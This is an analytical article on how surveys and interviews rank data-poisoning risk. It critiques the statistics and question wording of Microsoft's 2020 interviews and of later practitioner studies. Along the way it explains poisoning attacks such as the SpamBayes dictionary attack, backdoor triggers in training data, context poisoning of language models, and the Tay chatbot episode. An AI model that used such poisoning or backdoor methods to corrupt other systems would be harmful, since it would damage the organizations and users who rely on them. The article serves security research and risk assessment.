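# How organizations rank data poisoning risk in surveys and interviews

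## Data poisoning and the questions surveys ask about it

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone deliberately alters the data a machine-learning system learns from, so that the system works worse or behaves as the attacker wants. It is studied in adversarial machine learning, the field that covers attacks on such systems and defences against them. Since 2020, researchers, consulting firms and security vendors have asked people who build or protect machine-learning systems which attacks concern them. Poisoning has often ranked first or near the top, beginning with Microsoft's interviews at 28 organizations in 2020, although few cases of it have been publicly documented.

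The meaning of a data poisoning ranking depends on how respondents understood the term, which other attacks they ranked with it, and what the interviewer asked about each attack.

### How poisoning works

Spam filters give the clearest example of data poisoning. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) analyzes an attack on SpamBayes, a filter that had been downloaded more than 700,000 times by then. An organization runs its incoming mail through the filter and retrains it about once a week on the messages received, each labeled as spam or legitimate. The attacker can only send e-mail and has no direct access to the filter or the labels.

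For each word the filter counts how many spam messages and how many legitimate ones contain it, and turns the counts into a score between 0 and 1:

P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers that contain the word w. SpamBayes then moves the scores of words that are rare in the training data towards a preset value and combines the most informative scores in a new message into one number. It labels the message legitimate if this number is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise.

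The attacker sends messages filled with ordinary words, in the simplest version an entire English dictionary of 98,568 entries. Anyone labeling these messages will correctly mark them as spam, so at the next retraining every word in the dictionary is counted in more spam messages. Suppose, with invented counts, that the training data holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and that the word "tender" occurs in ten legitimate messages and no spam. After 101 attack messages, its raw spam score rises from 0 to about 0.91. A common word that had occurred in 400 legitimate messages and 20 spam messages rises only from 0.05 to 0.23, so the attack mostly affects rarer words.

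Nelson and colleagues found that adding 101 attack messages to a training set of 10,000 made the spam filter misfile so much legitimate mail that most users would gain nothing by keeping the filter. The 1% figure understates how much text the attack adds, because the messages are very long: 204 of them, filled with words from internet newsgroups, held about 6.4 times as much text as the whole original training set. A second version uses less text but requires the attacker to know more about the target message. For example, a contractor who wants a rival's bid to be filtered out could send spam full of the rival's company, product and staff names. When the attacker could guess only 30% of the words in the target message, 300 attack messages still changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets, though the test had just 20 targets.

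A later experiment found much less harm. In *SpamDam* (2024), a study of text-message spam, researchers simulated attackers who report harmless messages as spam, hoping the reports will end up in the training data. At the poisoning levels the researchers considered practical, recall (the share of spam the filter catches) dropped by at most 1.60%, and the false alarm rate hardly changed. The harm from poisoning therefore depends on the learning method and on how much of the data an outsider can reach. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs control over training, though they list a few documented cases, including attempts on Gmail's spam filter.

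### The attacks that stand beside it

A backdoor is a form of poisoning that makes a model misbehave only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters* (2023) describes an experiment that appended a trigger to a tenth of the spam in the training data and relabelled those messages as legitimate, so that the filter would learn to let through spam containing the trigger.

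In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to an already trained model so that the model gives a wrong answer, without changing the training data. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, counts e-mails designed to get past a spam filter as adversarial examples.

Model stealing, or model extraction, means copying a model's behaviour by querying it many times. A competitor could send the filter thousands of messages, record how it classifies each one and train a copy on the results. Membership inference means working out from a model's answers whether a given record was in its training data. This might reveal little for a spam filter, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that if the training data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, membership alone reveals something private.

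Respondents may not draw these distinctions the same way, and specialists don't always either. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that some researchers use "poisoning" strictly for tampering with the data a victim uses to train a model, while others include tampering with the training procedure and handing the victim a finished model, which Fendley and colleagues call model poisoning. There is also context poisoning, where the attacker plants false or hostile text in what a deployed language model reads, without touching the training data. A respondent who ticks "poisoning" on a list may have any of these in mind.

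In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) partly avoided this problem by describing each attack in two sentences without naming it. Their questionnaire was for practitioners, people who build, run or secure machine-learning systems at work. They described poisoning as "Altering training data to harm model performance during deployment", followed by a plainer restatement.

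### Six things to ask about an attack

Damage is the simplest of the six. The Microsoft interviewers asked, "Which attack would affect your org the most?" The word "would" lets respondents judge the damage without considering whether anyone will attempt the attack.

Likelihood is separate from damage, and an answer about it means little without a period of time. Grosse and colleagues asked about the likelihood of attacks in the next 12 months, on a scale from very low to very high. However, they asked about attacks on the respondent's AI systems in general, so the answers don't show whether respondents considered poisoning more or less likely than evasion. Risk in the usual sense depends on both damage and likelihood. Vassilev and colleagues define it by how far an event threatens an organization and how severe the outcome would be. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) name the same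 two factors in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the report on the Microsoft interviews.

When respondents rate the relevance of data poisoning, they judge whether the threat makes sense in their own work. A company that trains its models only on its own staff's measurements may call poisoning irrelevant and still believe that it would be ruinous elsewhere. Each respondent decides how much weight to give to access, motive, likelihood and damage.

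An organization's worry about data poisoning may reflect a careful estimate of the risk, a news story, or discomfort with a threat it cannot judge. Questions about preparedness concern the organization's defenses. A low preparedness score may mean that the organization neglected a serious threat, or that it considered the threat remote and spent its money on something else.

The last of the six questions is whether an attack has happened. It is the only one about past events, but the answers are self-reported and nobody has checked them. Respondents can also report only the attacks they noticed. Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning which degrades a whole model usually shows up in the ordinary performance figures, whereas an attack on a few chosen inputs is much harder to defend against. A backdoored model may perform normally until the trigger appears. A count of zero therefore doesn't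 rule out attacks, and a higher count may include faults that no attacker caused.

These quantities are easily confused, even in careful work. Grosse and colleagues summarize the Microsoft result as showing that companies fear poisoning most, and say that their own data confirm it. The Microsoft question was about effect and theirs was about relevance, so neither measured fear, though both results may well reflect it.

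### Formats

The format of the question also affects the result. A forced-choice question, which lets respondents pick only one item from a list, produces a clear winner but gives almost no information about the other items. If four respondents in ten pick poisoning, three pick evasion and three pick model stealing, poisoning comes first even if the other six consider it the least of their problems. An attack that everybody ranks second gets no votes. Listing poisoning and backdoors separately also splits votes that a single entry would have collected.

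A question that asks for the top five threats counts respondents' lower choices as well as their first choices. The share of respondents who include an attack shows how widely people recognize it as a problem. But unless they also rank their five, a threat that everyone would put fifth scores higher than one that half would put first and the rest would leave out. Picking five is also a more meaningful choice from a list of thirty threats than from a list of six, where it rules out only one.

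Unlike a forced choice, a rating scale has respondents score each attack separately, so two attacks can tie and all of them can score low. But people may rate almost any attack as relevant once somebody has described it to them. Grosse and colleagues tested for this by including a made-up attack, in which training data supposedly deletes the model. Some participants reported high concern about it, although the group as a whole rated it well below the real attacks. Order was another problem, because poisoning always came first in their questionnaire and they could not randomize the sequence. They suspect that respondents tired as they went on, but say that poisoning may really be the most feared attack.

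An open question offers no list of answers. If it is asked before anyone mentions an attack, the unprompted answers show what is already on the respondent's mind. Open questions and lists can produce very different results. After the 2008 US presidential election, Pew Research Center asked people which single issue had mattered most to their vote, and 58% chose the economy from a list of five options, while 35% named it when they had to supply the answer themselves. Ferrario and Stantcheva warn in *Eliciting People's First-Order Concerns* that lists may prime respondents to pick answers they would not have thought of and may omit answers that matter.

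People skip open questions more often than closed ones, according to Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*, and researchers have to interpret the answers they do get. Two researchers on the Grosse study coded the replies over four rounds and were still unsure whether a reply such as "data security" referred to attacks, privacy or data quality. Not mentioning poisoning is also weak evidence that a respondent thinks it harmless, because the same person might call it very relevant after reading a description.

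### One company, two rankings

The question a survey asks can determine how threats rank. Suppose the managers of a hypothetical company face two threats: poisoning of a model the business depends on, and phishing, in which fraudulent messages trick staff into giving up passwords or money. Suppose also that they know the true figures, which no real company does.

| | Poisoning | Phishing | Ranks first |
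|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if it happens | $20 million | $200,000 | Poisoning |
| Chance in a year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | Phishing |
| Expected loss in a year | $20,000 | $100,000 | Phishing |
| Cases to expect in a year among 100 such companies | 0.1 | 50 | Phishing |

Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Poisoning ranks first by a factor of 100 when managers are asked "Which would hurt most?", but phishing ranks first by a factor of five on expected loss. Both rankings are correct, and the managers did not change their minds between them.

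Expected loss is not always the better guide, either. One poisoning attack would bankrupt a company with $5 million in reserve, but the same company could absorb a successful phishing attack every two years. Its managers have good reason to rank poisoning first, even though it is rarer.

The ranking by expected loss is also sensitive to the estimated chance of poisoning. Poisoning would tie with phishing if that chance were 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 1,000, and managers could hardly tell from experience which figure is right. Among 100 such companies, the probability that none suffers a poisoning attack in a given year is about 90% at the lower rate and about 61% at the higher one. A respondent who has never seen the attack must estimate the likelihood from some other source or answer based on the damage alone.

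Real respondents have less information than these managers, because they have no agreed figure for the loss either. Yet they have ranked poisoning at or near the top in survey after survey. Why do they rank it so high when so few people have recorded an attack?

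## 2020: Microsoft's interviews at 28 organizations

Siva Kumar and seven colleagues at Microsoft produced the first of these rankings by interviewing people at 28 organizations about how they protect machine-learning systems from attackers. They posted the results in February 2020 and published them in that year's IEEE Security and Privacy Workshops. Poisoning ranked first among eleven attacks, with ten picks.

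The ranking was a side result, and the question about the worst attack takes up one table and four short comments in the paper. Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted to extend the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of practices for writing secure software, to machine learning. These practices grew out of Microsoft's response to the Code Red worm, which hit its web servers in 2001, when the company stopped writing new software for two months to fix known security bugs. Other companies then adopted them. Most of the paper lists what developers and security staff lack, such as a shared catalogue of attacks, logs that an investigator could use, a way to score vulnerabilities and guidance on repairing a model after an attack.

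### Who took part

Eighteen of the organizations had more than 1,000 employees and ten were small or medium-sized businesses. Ten worked in cybersecurity, five in healthcare and four in government. Two were banks, two were consultancies, and fields such as publishing, agriculture and food processing had one each. The study included no startups, and all the organizations had relatively mature investments in machine learning. Sixteen built their models with software frameworks such as TensorFlow or PyTorch, ten used ready-made services from cloud companies, and two built everything themselves.

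At each organization the interviewers spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure. Sometimes one person did both jobs. Two people could easily have disagreed about the worst attack, because a developer works with the training data and a security officer deals with break-ins. Siva Kumar and colleagues report one set of results for each organization and do not explain how they settled any disagreements.

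### Eleven attacks and one pick

The interviewers walked each organization through the attacks in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue by Microsoft and Harvard researchers. They then asked each organization to name the one attack that would affect it the most. The table gives the answers, with short descriptions based on the catalogue.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Picks |
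|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Contaminates the training phase to get a chosen result | 10 |
| Model stealing | Copies a model by querying it | 6 |
| Model inversion | Recovers private features or training data by querying the model | 4 |
| Backdoored machine learning | Trains a model for a customer and hides a trigger in it | 4 |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a record was in the training data | 3 |
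| Adversarial examples | Alters an input to get a chosen answer | 2 |
| Reprogramming | Makes a model do a task its makers did not intend | 0 |
| Physical adversarial examples | Fools a model with a real object, such as specially printed glasses | 0 |
| Malicious provider recovering training data | Supplies the model and extracts the customer's data from it | 0 |
| Attacking the supply chain | Tampers with a ready-made model that others download | 0 |
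| Exploiting software dependencies | Uses an ordinary bug in software the model relies on | 0 |

Siva Kumar and colleagues write that physical adversarial examples "resonated with the respondents", but suggest that nobody ranked them first because the organizations had no physical products like cars or drones.

The picks add up to 29, although there were 28 organizations and each could choose only one attack. The first and last versions of the paper both have this total, and neither explains it. The paper's table of sectors also adds up to 29, and it lists 23 organizations in security-sensitive fields where the text has 22. The tables of company size and of ways to build models both add up to 28. Perhaps the authors dropped a 29th organization but left it in two tables, or perhaps the developer and the security officer at one organization each gave an answer. A simple error is just as possible.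 Even if the extra pick was for poisoning, poisoning would still rank first, with nine picks to six for model stealing.

The paper also gives inconsistent counts of organizations that say they lack the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The count is 25 of 28 in the introduction but 22 of 25 in the findings, which exclude three government organizations that did not answer satisfactorily. The larger figure seems to count those three as lacking tools. Microsoft repeated that figure in October 2020 in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think*, when it released a catalogue of attacks compiled with the research organization MITRE. These errors are small, but in a sample of 28, miscounting one organization changes a percentage by more than three points.

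### Ten picks against six

Ten out of 28 is 36%. Suppose that the interviewers had drawn the organizations at random from everyone who uses machine learning. The Wilson formula, which statisticians use for shares in small samples, then gives a range of plausible values for the share of all users who would put poisoning first:

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (10/28), n is the sample size (28), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.374 ± 0.167, or about 21% to 54%. Using 29 instead of 28 gives about 20% to 53%. The interviews are therefore compatible with a population in which anywhere from about one in five to slightly more than half of organizations would put poisoning first.

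Poisoning's lead over model stealing, ten picks to six, is also uncertain. If organizations in general were evenly split between the two attacks, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 45% of the time (two-sided sign test, p ≈ 0.45). Poisoning would have needed 13 of the 16 picks for p to fall below the customary 5%.

Poisoning stood out from the list as a whole, although its lead over the runner-up could easily be luck. If the 28 organizations had each picked one of the eleven attacks at random, each attack would have received about 2.5 picks on average, and fewer than one such survey in 800 would have given any attack the ten picks that poisoning received.

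The interval and the test both assume a random sample, but this was a convenience sample, since Siva Kumar and colleagues do not describe any random selection. They acknowledge that 28 organizations may not represent the whole industry, that security-sensitive fields dominate the sample, and that most of the organizations operate and have their headquarters in the United States or Europe. The interval accounts only for chance variation in random sampling, not for differences between the organizations Microsoft reached and those it did not. Interviewing more organizations of the same kind would narrow the interval without removing those differences.

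The ten cybersecurity companies show how this could matter. Such companies may train their models on files that strangers submit. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker who submits harmless antivirus software as malware so that a model learns to block it. A security company has more reason to fear this than a publisher does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five of the ten cybersecurity companies and five of the 18 other organizations picked poisoning, or 36% of the sample. If cybersecurity companies made up only 2% of all organizations that use machine learning, the true share would be about 28%. Siva Kumar and colleagues do not break down the picks by sector, so nobody can make this correction with real figures.

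### How the list divides the vote

The catalogue has separate entries for poisoning and for "backdoored machine learning", in which a customer pays a malicious company to train a model and gets one with a hidden trigger. If it had counted backdoors as poisoning, as Vassilev and colleagues do, and respondents who picked either entry had picked the combined one, 14 of the 28 organizations would have picked poisoning.

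Model inversion and membership inference both expose data about people. The catalogue describes an experiment in which researchers used model inversion to reconstruct faces from a model, and online workers could then pick the person out of a line-up with 95% accuracy. Combined into a single entry for attacks on privacy, the two would have had seven picks, moving model stealing from second place to third.

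Poisoning no longer ranks first if the attacks are grouped by what they compromise. The catalogue labels attacks as compromising confidentiality (someone learns what they should not), integrity (someone changes what the system does) or availability (people can no longer use it). The confidentiality attacks of model stealing, model inversion and membership inference have 13 picks together, while the integrity attacks of poisoning and adversarial examples have 12. The four picks for backdoored models count towards both groups, because the catalogue gives them both labels. A survey that offered these broad categories might have found that companies worry about secrets getting out at least as much as about tampering.

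These sums assume that respondents who chose a narrow entry would have chosen the broader one, and that nobody else would have changed their answer. Respondents might have answered differently with a shorter list. But the same 29 answers support several rankings, and the published one depends on how the catalogue divides its entries.

In the comments below the table, Siva Kumar and colleagues write that organizations care most about attacks that could lead to a breach of privacy, and they quote a bank that wanted to protect the client and employee information in its models. But the two privacy attacks together received three fewer picks than poisoning. Adding model stealing would bring the total to 13 and support the statement, but they treat model stealing as a separate concern about intellectual property. They may have based the statement on the conversations rather than the picks.

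### What the respondents knew

Only five of the 28 organizations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Even if all five picked poisoning, about half of its ten picks came from organizations without that knowledge. One respondent called ordinary software attacks a "known unknown" and attacks on their models an "unknown unknown".

Many security analysts believed that frameworks such as TensorFlow were already secure against adversarial attacks. Siva Kumar and colleagues think that the analysts were used to traditional software and assumed that a company like Google would have tested whatever it released. Some organizations that bought machine learning as a service expected the provider to handle security. One machine-learning engineer wanted to know what the worst outcome would be if someone fooled the system. Respondents need to know this to judge which attack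 would affect their organization the most, so many of their picks were probably guesses.

All 28 organizations said the security of AI systems was important to their business, but only six, all of them large or in government, were ready to assign staff to it. So at least four of the ten or so organizations that picked poisoning were not ready to assign anyone. One security analyst said targeted phishing e-mails and malware were the top threats, while attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

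An organization could pick poisoning and assign no staff to it without contradicting itself, because the question was about damage, not likelihood. Phishing was not on the list. The closest option to a traditional attack was the exploitation of software bugs, which nobody picked, although the analyst's remark suggests that conventional threats took up most of the security staff's attention. The ranking compares poisoning only with other attacks on machine learning, so it cannot show where poisoning ranks among all the threats an organization faces.

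### Tay

Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning caught the attention of companies "perhaps because of the cultural significance of Tay", a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 to talk with users and learn from them. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* cites evidence that Tay's makers programmed it to avoid topics such as the police killing of Eric Garner. Users nevertheless sent it abusive messages, and Tay began to post racist and sexist comments and wrote that it agreed with Hitler. TechBeacon's *Adversarial machine learning* reports that Microsoft took Tay offline within 24 hours and apologized for "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

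Whether this was training-data poisoning depends on how Tay came to make the offensive posts. In *Six Security Considerations for Machine Learning Solutions*, Microsoft calls the episode an early example of data poisoning and says Tay learned from its exchanges on Twitter, but also that attackers exploited its "repeat after me" function. According to the TechBeacon article, too, the bot often just repeated comments.

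If a user told Tay to repeat a slur and it did, the user was abusing a badly designed feature, and training data played no part. If Tay learned the slur from one conversation and later used it with someone who had done nothing to provoke it, users had poisoned its training data. According to the 2019 catalogue, some of Tay's past conversations went into its training and tainted later ones, so the incident was probably partly poisoning. No public account seems to give the number of offensive posts that came from learning and the number that were repetition. Incident databases tend to ignore this distinction. PromptRiskDB, for example, titles its entry *Tay Poisoning*.

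There is little evidence that Tay influenced the picks. Siva Kumar and colleagues do not report how many of the ten organizations mentioned Tay. They quote one medium-sized financial technology company, which used machine learning to suggest products to customers and worried about inappropriate recommendations "like attack on Tay". The company feared public embarrassment, which either kind of attack could cause.

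The interviewers may also have brought up Tay themselves. The catalogue's two examples of poisoning are Tay and an experiment in which researchers made 8% of a medical dataset malicious, which changed the recommended dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, by about 75% for half of the patients. Tay is the only clear case on the list in which members of the public attacked a product in use. Nearly all the examples for the other ten attacks are research demonstrations or hypothetical scenarios. If the interviewers went through the examples along with the definitions, respondents heard about a famous failure just before they were asked to choose. Hearing about it from Microsoft's own employees may have made the story more convincing.

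The interviewers' own views may also have influenced the answers. In November 2019, Andrew Marshall and colleagues, including Siva Kumar, called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning. Both later co-wrote the interview paper. The two papers do not make clear whether this opinion came before the interviews. If it did, the interviewers may have described poisoning more vividly than other attacks, even while trying not to. The order of the list is a less likely explanation for poisoning's ranking, because the catalogue puts adversarial examples first and they received only two picks.

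Respondents could also have had good reasons to pick poisoning that were unrelated to Tay or the interviewers. Marshall and colleagues argue that companies have no standard way to detect poisoned data or limit the harm, and that many train on public datasets that nobody has checked. A respondent who knew their company did this could reasonably have put poisoning first. The published answers don't show whether a respondent chose poisoning for this reason or because they remembered Tay.

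### From ten picks to "most feared"

Later authors often overstated the result. On May 14, 2020, three months after the paper appeared, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* described most of the organizations as clustered around concerns about data poisoning, although about two thirds of them had picked something else.

In June 2020, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues wrote in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that poisoning was the number one concern of industry practitioners, which is a fair description of the table. They also wrote that companies were "significantly more afraid" of poisoning than of other threats, but its lead over model stealing is not statistically significant. Their own experiments gave less cause for alarm. When they repeated several published poisoning attacks on image classifiers under more ordinary training conditions, with a common training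 algorithm and with flipped and cropped copies of the images, the success rate of one attack fell from 92% to 51%, and that of another from 88% to 19%.

Siva Kumar later made a broader claim than his data supported. "Most organizations are worried about their data being poisoned or corrupted by an adversary," he told Dark Reading, in *Companies Must Assess Threats to AI & ML Systems in 2022*. He may well be right, since a company that picked model stealing could also have worried about poisoning, and he had heard the whole conversations, of which the paper prints only a few sentences. But the paper counted only each organization's first choice, so readers cannot use it to check his claim.

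In April 2022, *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues) reported that the interviews had revealed poisoning to be the threat companies fear most. Grosse and colleagues repeated this in July. Both papers cite the interviews correctly, but neither mentions that the finding rests on ten answers.

The strongest version appeared in the January 2024 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks. NIST (2024) stated that a Microsoft report, almost certainly the interview paper, had revealed that poisoning attacks "are considered to be the most critical vulnerability" of machine-learning systems in production. The interviews could not establish which vulnerability was the most critical in deployed systems, because respondents had answered a question about damage to their own organizations and most had no working knowledge of the field. The security vendor Venafi then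 presented the phrase as Microsoft's own conclusion in *AI Under Fire*, a blog post about the NIST document. In the March 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues removed the claim and wrote only that poisoning attacks had gained more attention in industry.

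## 2021–2023: Interviews on what practitioners understand by an attack

The published picks behind the Microsoft ranking don't show what each respondent understood by "poisoning", though people who repeated the ranking assumed that respondents meant what researchers mean. The interviewers had explained the term, but most of the organizations had no working knowledge of the field. Between 2021 and 2023, three groups of researchers studied what practitioners understood by such attacks, one with a questionnaire about familiarity and two with long interviews. None ranked the attacks, but their results help in interpreting rankings.

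### Who has heard of poisoning

For *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (2021), Boenisch, Battis and colleagues measured awareness with an online questionnaire. They first ran a pilot in which 41 people at AI-related companies in eleven European countries and 32 students answered open questions about threats to machine-learning models. The researchers identified four attacks in the replies: poisoning, evasion, inversion (recovering private data from a model) and impersonation (making a model take the attacker for someone else). So at least some respondents mentioned poisoning without seeing it on a list.

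The main study ran from July to October 2020. The researchers posted a link on their institutions' websites, on social media and in machine-learning groups on Reddit and LinkedIn, and did not pay participants. Of the 1,471 people who clicked on it, 94 finished the questionnaire, and 83 remained after the researchers removed the students. Some later papers give the sample as 72, but the number in the study itself is 83.

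Each of the 83 respondents read a short explanation of the four attacks and marked, for each one, whether they knew it and whether they had taken measures against it. Each attack was familiar to more than half of them, and 24% had never heard of any. Familiarity did not differ significantly between the attacks (χ² = 1.12 with three degrees of freedom, corrected p = 0.77). If that holds more widely, familiarity alone does not explain why poisoning comes first in rankings. The questionnaire had no question about which attack worried people most, so it can't confirm or contradict the Microsoft result.

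Boenisch and colleagues probably found that 10–20% of respondents had done something to protect a model against a given attack. In the text, they write that only 10–20% had implemented an attack, for instance to test a defence. But they describe the item as being about defences, both in their account of the questionnaire and in the caption of the chart with these answers.

They also combined answers about attacks and defences into an awareness score, on which the least aware respondent got 0 and the most aware got 1. They call the median of 0.39 low, but the score only compares respondents with each other, so it can't show whether their awareness is low in absolute terms. The 24% who knew none of the attacks are better evidence of low awareness.

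The score is more useful for comparing respondents. Sixty-five percent said that securing their models was important or very important, yet they were hardly more aware than the rest (correlation 0.07). Years of experience with machine learning correlated more strongly with awareness (0.36), and formal education made no detectable difference. The survey's introduction described it as a study of security and privacy awareness, and Boenisch and colleagues suspect that some people called security important because it seemed the right answer.

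### Fifteen people and a whiteboard

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 15 people to learn how they pictured their systems and the ways to attack them. A revised version came out in 2022 as *Industrial Practitioners' Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning*. The researchers first approached two multinational companies with more than 140,000 employees each, but both refused after internal risk assessments. They then recruited from smaller firms through their own networks, start-up databases, LinkedIn and e-mail, offering each participant a €20 voucher. All 15 worked at European organizations with fewer than 200 employees. Seven of them shared three employers, so the sample covers at most eleven companies.

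The interviewees knew machine learning well. Nine of the 14 who returned a background questionnaire had a doctorate, and the group averaged 6.64 correct answers out of eight on a test where guessing would have yielded 2.66. They knew much less about attacks. Most had heard of poisoning, but only one person claimed to know any attack well enough to write down the mathematics, and that attack was evasion.

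Each interview took about 40 minutes. Participants described a project and drew its pipeline, the steps from collecting data to using the model, on a digital whiteboard. They then talked about security problems they had met or could imagine. The interviewers waited until after this discussion to show them descriptions of evasion, poisoning and membership inference and ask whether each was relevant to the project. Five of the 15 participants had not mentioned any attack on machine learning before seeing these descriptions.

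The description of poisoning covered both attackers who want to lower a model's accuracy and attackers who want to install a backdoor. Its example was a classifier that labels every picture containing a smiley as a cat. One participant, thinking aloud, said that the only way to "install a backdoor into our models" would be through Python modules that were "somewhat wicked", and linked the word "backdoor" to those modules in a drawing. This participant evidently understood "backdoor" in its usual computer security sense, as a hidden way into a piece of software. Another, who worked in retail, guessed that poisoning might be "for the neural network" and said an attacker would have to "get through the Google cloud infrastructure". But poisoning often needs no break-in. A spammer can send a filter messages containing a whole dictionary, and the company itself adds them to the training data.

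Participants did the same with other attacks. Evasion requires only a crafted input, yet someone at a healthcare company said the attacker would have to know "which keys we use", apparently meaning cryptographic keys. A colleague thought membership inference would be possible "only if you break in".

Bieringer and colleagues labelled the topics in each interview and checked which ones came up together. Model stealing and the theft of program code appeared together six times, and code theft appeared only once without model stealing. Poisoning and evasion had no particular tie to any ordinary security concern. On this evidence, model stealing, which came second in the Microsoft ranking, is more likely than poisoning to have received votes from people thinking of an ordinary break-in.

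Participants also used overlapping words for different attacks on the model. One gave evasion a low priority and described it as "injecting malicious data to basically make the model [...] predict the wrong things". Without context, a reader could easily mistake this for a description of poisoning.

Another participant worked in computer vision at a company whose users could upload images. The participant said people might upload something "not safe" or try to "get around something", but the company had not seen much of that, "so it's not really a concern, poisoning". Offensive images are a content moderation problem, and images designed to slip past a filter are evasion attacks. Uploading them is poisoning only if the company trains a model on the uploads and someone sends them to corrupt it. The participant may have meant this, but it isn't clear from the remark. On a questionnaire, this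 person would probably have rated poisoning as barely relevant because nobody had noticed an attack yet.

Others understood the attack well. A participant in business intelligence saw that a competitor could "screw our labeled dataset" and said that the company did not "blindly trust feedback from the user" and would have to check the data by hand. Formal training did not reliably predict who understood attacks. The participant who assigned poisoning to neural networks reported attending lectures on adversarial machine learning, while one who reported no security training correctly explained how to copy a model by sending it 100,000 images. Limiting a survey to respondents who call themselves knowledgeable would therefore not remove all the confusion.

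### Bad data with nobody behind it

Training data can also go wrong without an attacker. Staff mislabel records, sensors fail, and customers change their habits until last year's data no longer describes them. The model then gets worse, much as it would after a crude poisoning attack.

Bieringer and colleagues offer only indirect evidence that participants confused poisoning with poor data. They had labels for several kinds of confusion, such as mistaking one attack for another or mixing up attacks with ordinary security, but none for this kind. They did find that some of the routines companies used to maintain quality could also hinder an attacker. Three participants had people checking the system's work, though not as a defence. Another sent uncertain cases back to train a second version of the model, in order to improve it. One participant called the machine-learning pipeline "the less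 critical security problem" because the outcome would simply be unexpected performance, so to this person a successful attack would look much like any other drop in quality.

*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) reports a clearer case from interviews with 21 data scientists and engineers. One participant, describing how the team monitored its models, spoke of "data threats, whether the data is changing", and of comparing the current data with that of a month before. This procedure detects drift, the ordinary change of data over time, although the word "threats" suggests an attacker. The participant may have said "data drifts", since the two phrases sound alike and the researchers used a transcription service.

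A respondent who ticks "poisoning" on a list leaves no such trace. A vote for poisoning may be a vote for data quality, and a simple model shows how much this could matter. Let p be the share of respondents whose chief worry really is an attacker altering the training data. Let s be the share of these people who pick "poisoning", and f the share of everyone else who pick it too, because they are thinking of bad data or a break-in. The survey will then report

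observed share = s · p + f · (1 − p)

and the share the reader wants to know is

p = (observed share − f) / (s − f)

The observed share in the Microsoft interviews was 10 out of 28, or 36%. Nobody has measured s or f, so the values below are invented.

| Worried about poisoning and pick it (s) | Worried about something else and pick it (f) | Really worried most about poisoning (p) |
|---|---|---|
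| 100% | 0% | 36% |
| 90% | 10% | 32% |
| 90% | 20% | 22% |
| 60% | 5% | 56% |

In the third row, more than four in ten of the picks come from people who worry about something else. The last row shows the opposite error, where many people who fear poisoning choose another entry, for example because they think of poisoning as a data breach. Misunderstanding can therefore push poisoning's share up or down. Microsoft's interviewers went through each attack with the respondents, which should have kept f low, but a survey that prints only the word "poisoning" doesn't explain the attack.

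The difference also affects what a company does next. A company worried about bad data needs better labels and sensor checks, while one worried about an attacker first has to find out who outside the company can get records into the training set. Some measures, such as monitoring a model's accuracy, help with both, but Mink and colleagues point out that this reveals an attack only after the damage has begun.

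*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) repeats two findings: that practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft, and that their awareness of machine-learning security is generally low, with even those who know the risks struggling to evaluate their own systems. If the second finding is right, it is a reason for caution about which threats practitioners say worry them most.

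### From hearing of an attack to defending against it

Mink and colleagues wanted to know why so few companies defend their models. They advertised the interviews as a job on Upwork, a freelancing website, and paid $89 for 90 minutes. The advertisement did not mention security or privacy, so that people interested in those subjects would not be more likely to apply. They invited 23 people and dropped two who turned out to lack the required experience. The remaining 21 were aged 23 to 37 and spread over five continents. One was an acquaintance with whom they had tested the interview.

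The interviewers asked about education, daily work and general security before asking whether participants knew of adversarial machine learning. Nearly half did not. Only one participant had ever implemented a defence against such attacks.

Few participants had reason to learn about attacks on models in their jobs. They learned what a project, a compliance course or a degree required, and these rarely covered such attacks. Compliance courses dealt with passwords and phishing. Several participants had come across the subject only by chance, in podcasts or on sites such as Reddit, and those who tried research papers found them hard to follow or apply. Only one, who worked for a defence contractor, recalled a project in which such attacks were an explicit concern, and said they sound "like a boogeyman to a lot of engineers".

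Participants who knew of an attack still could not judge their own exposure to it. Only one participant reported testing a model for such weaknesses before release, and none watched for attacks afterwards. The usual performance measures use ordinary data, so they do not show how a model behaves when someone is trying to fool it.

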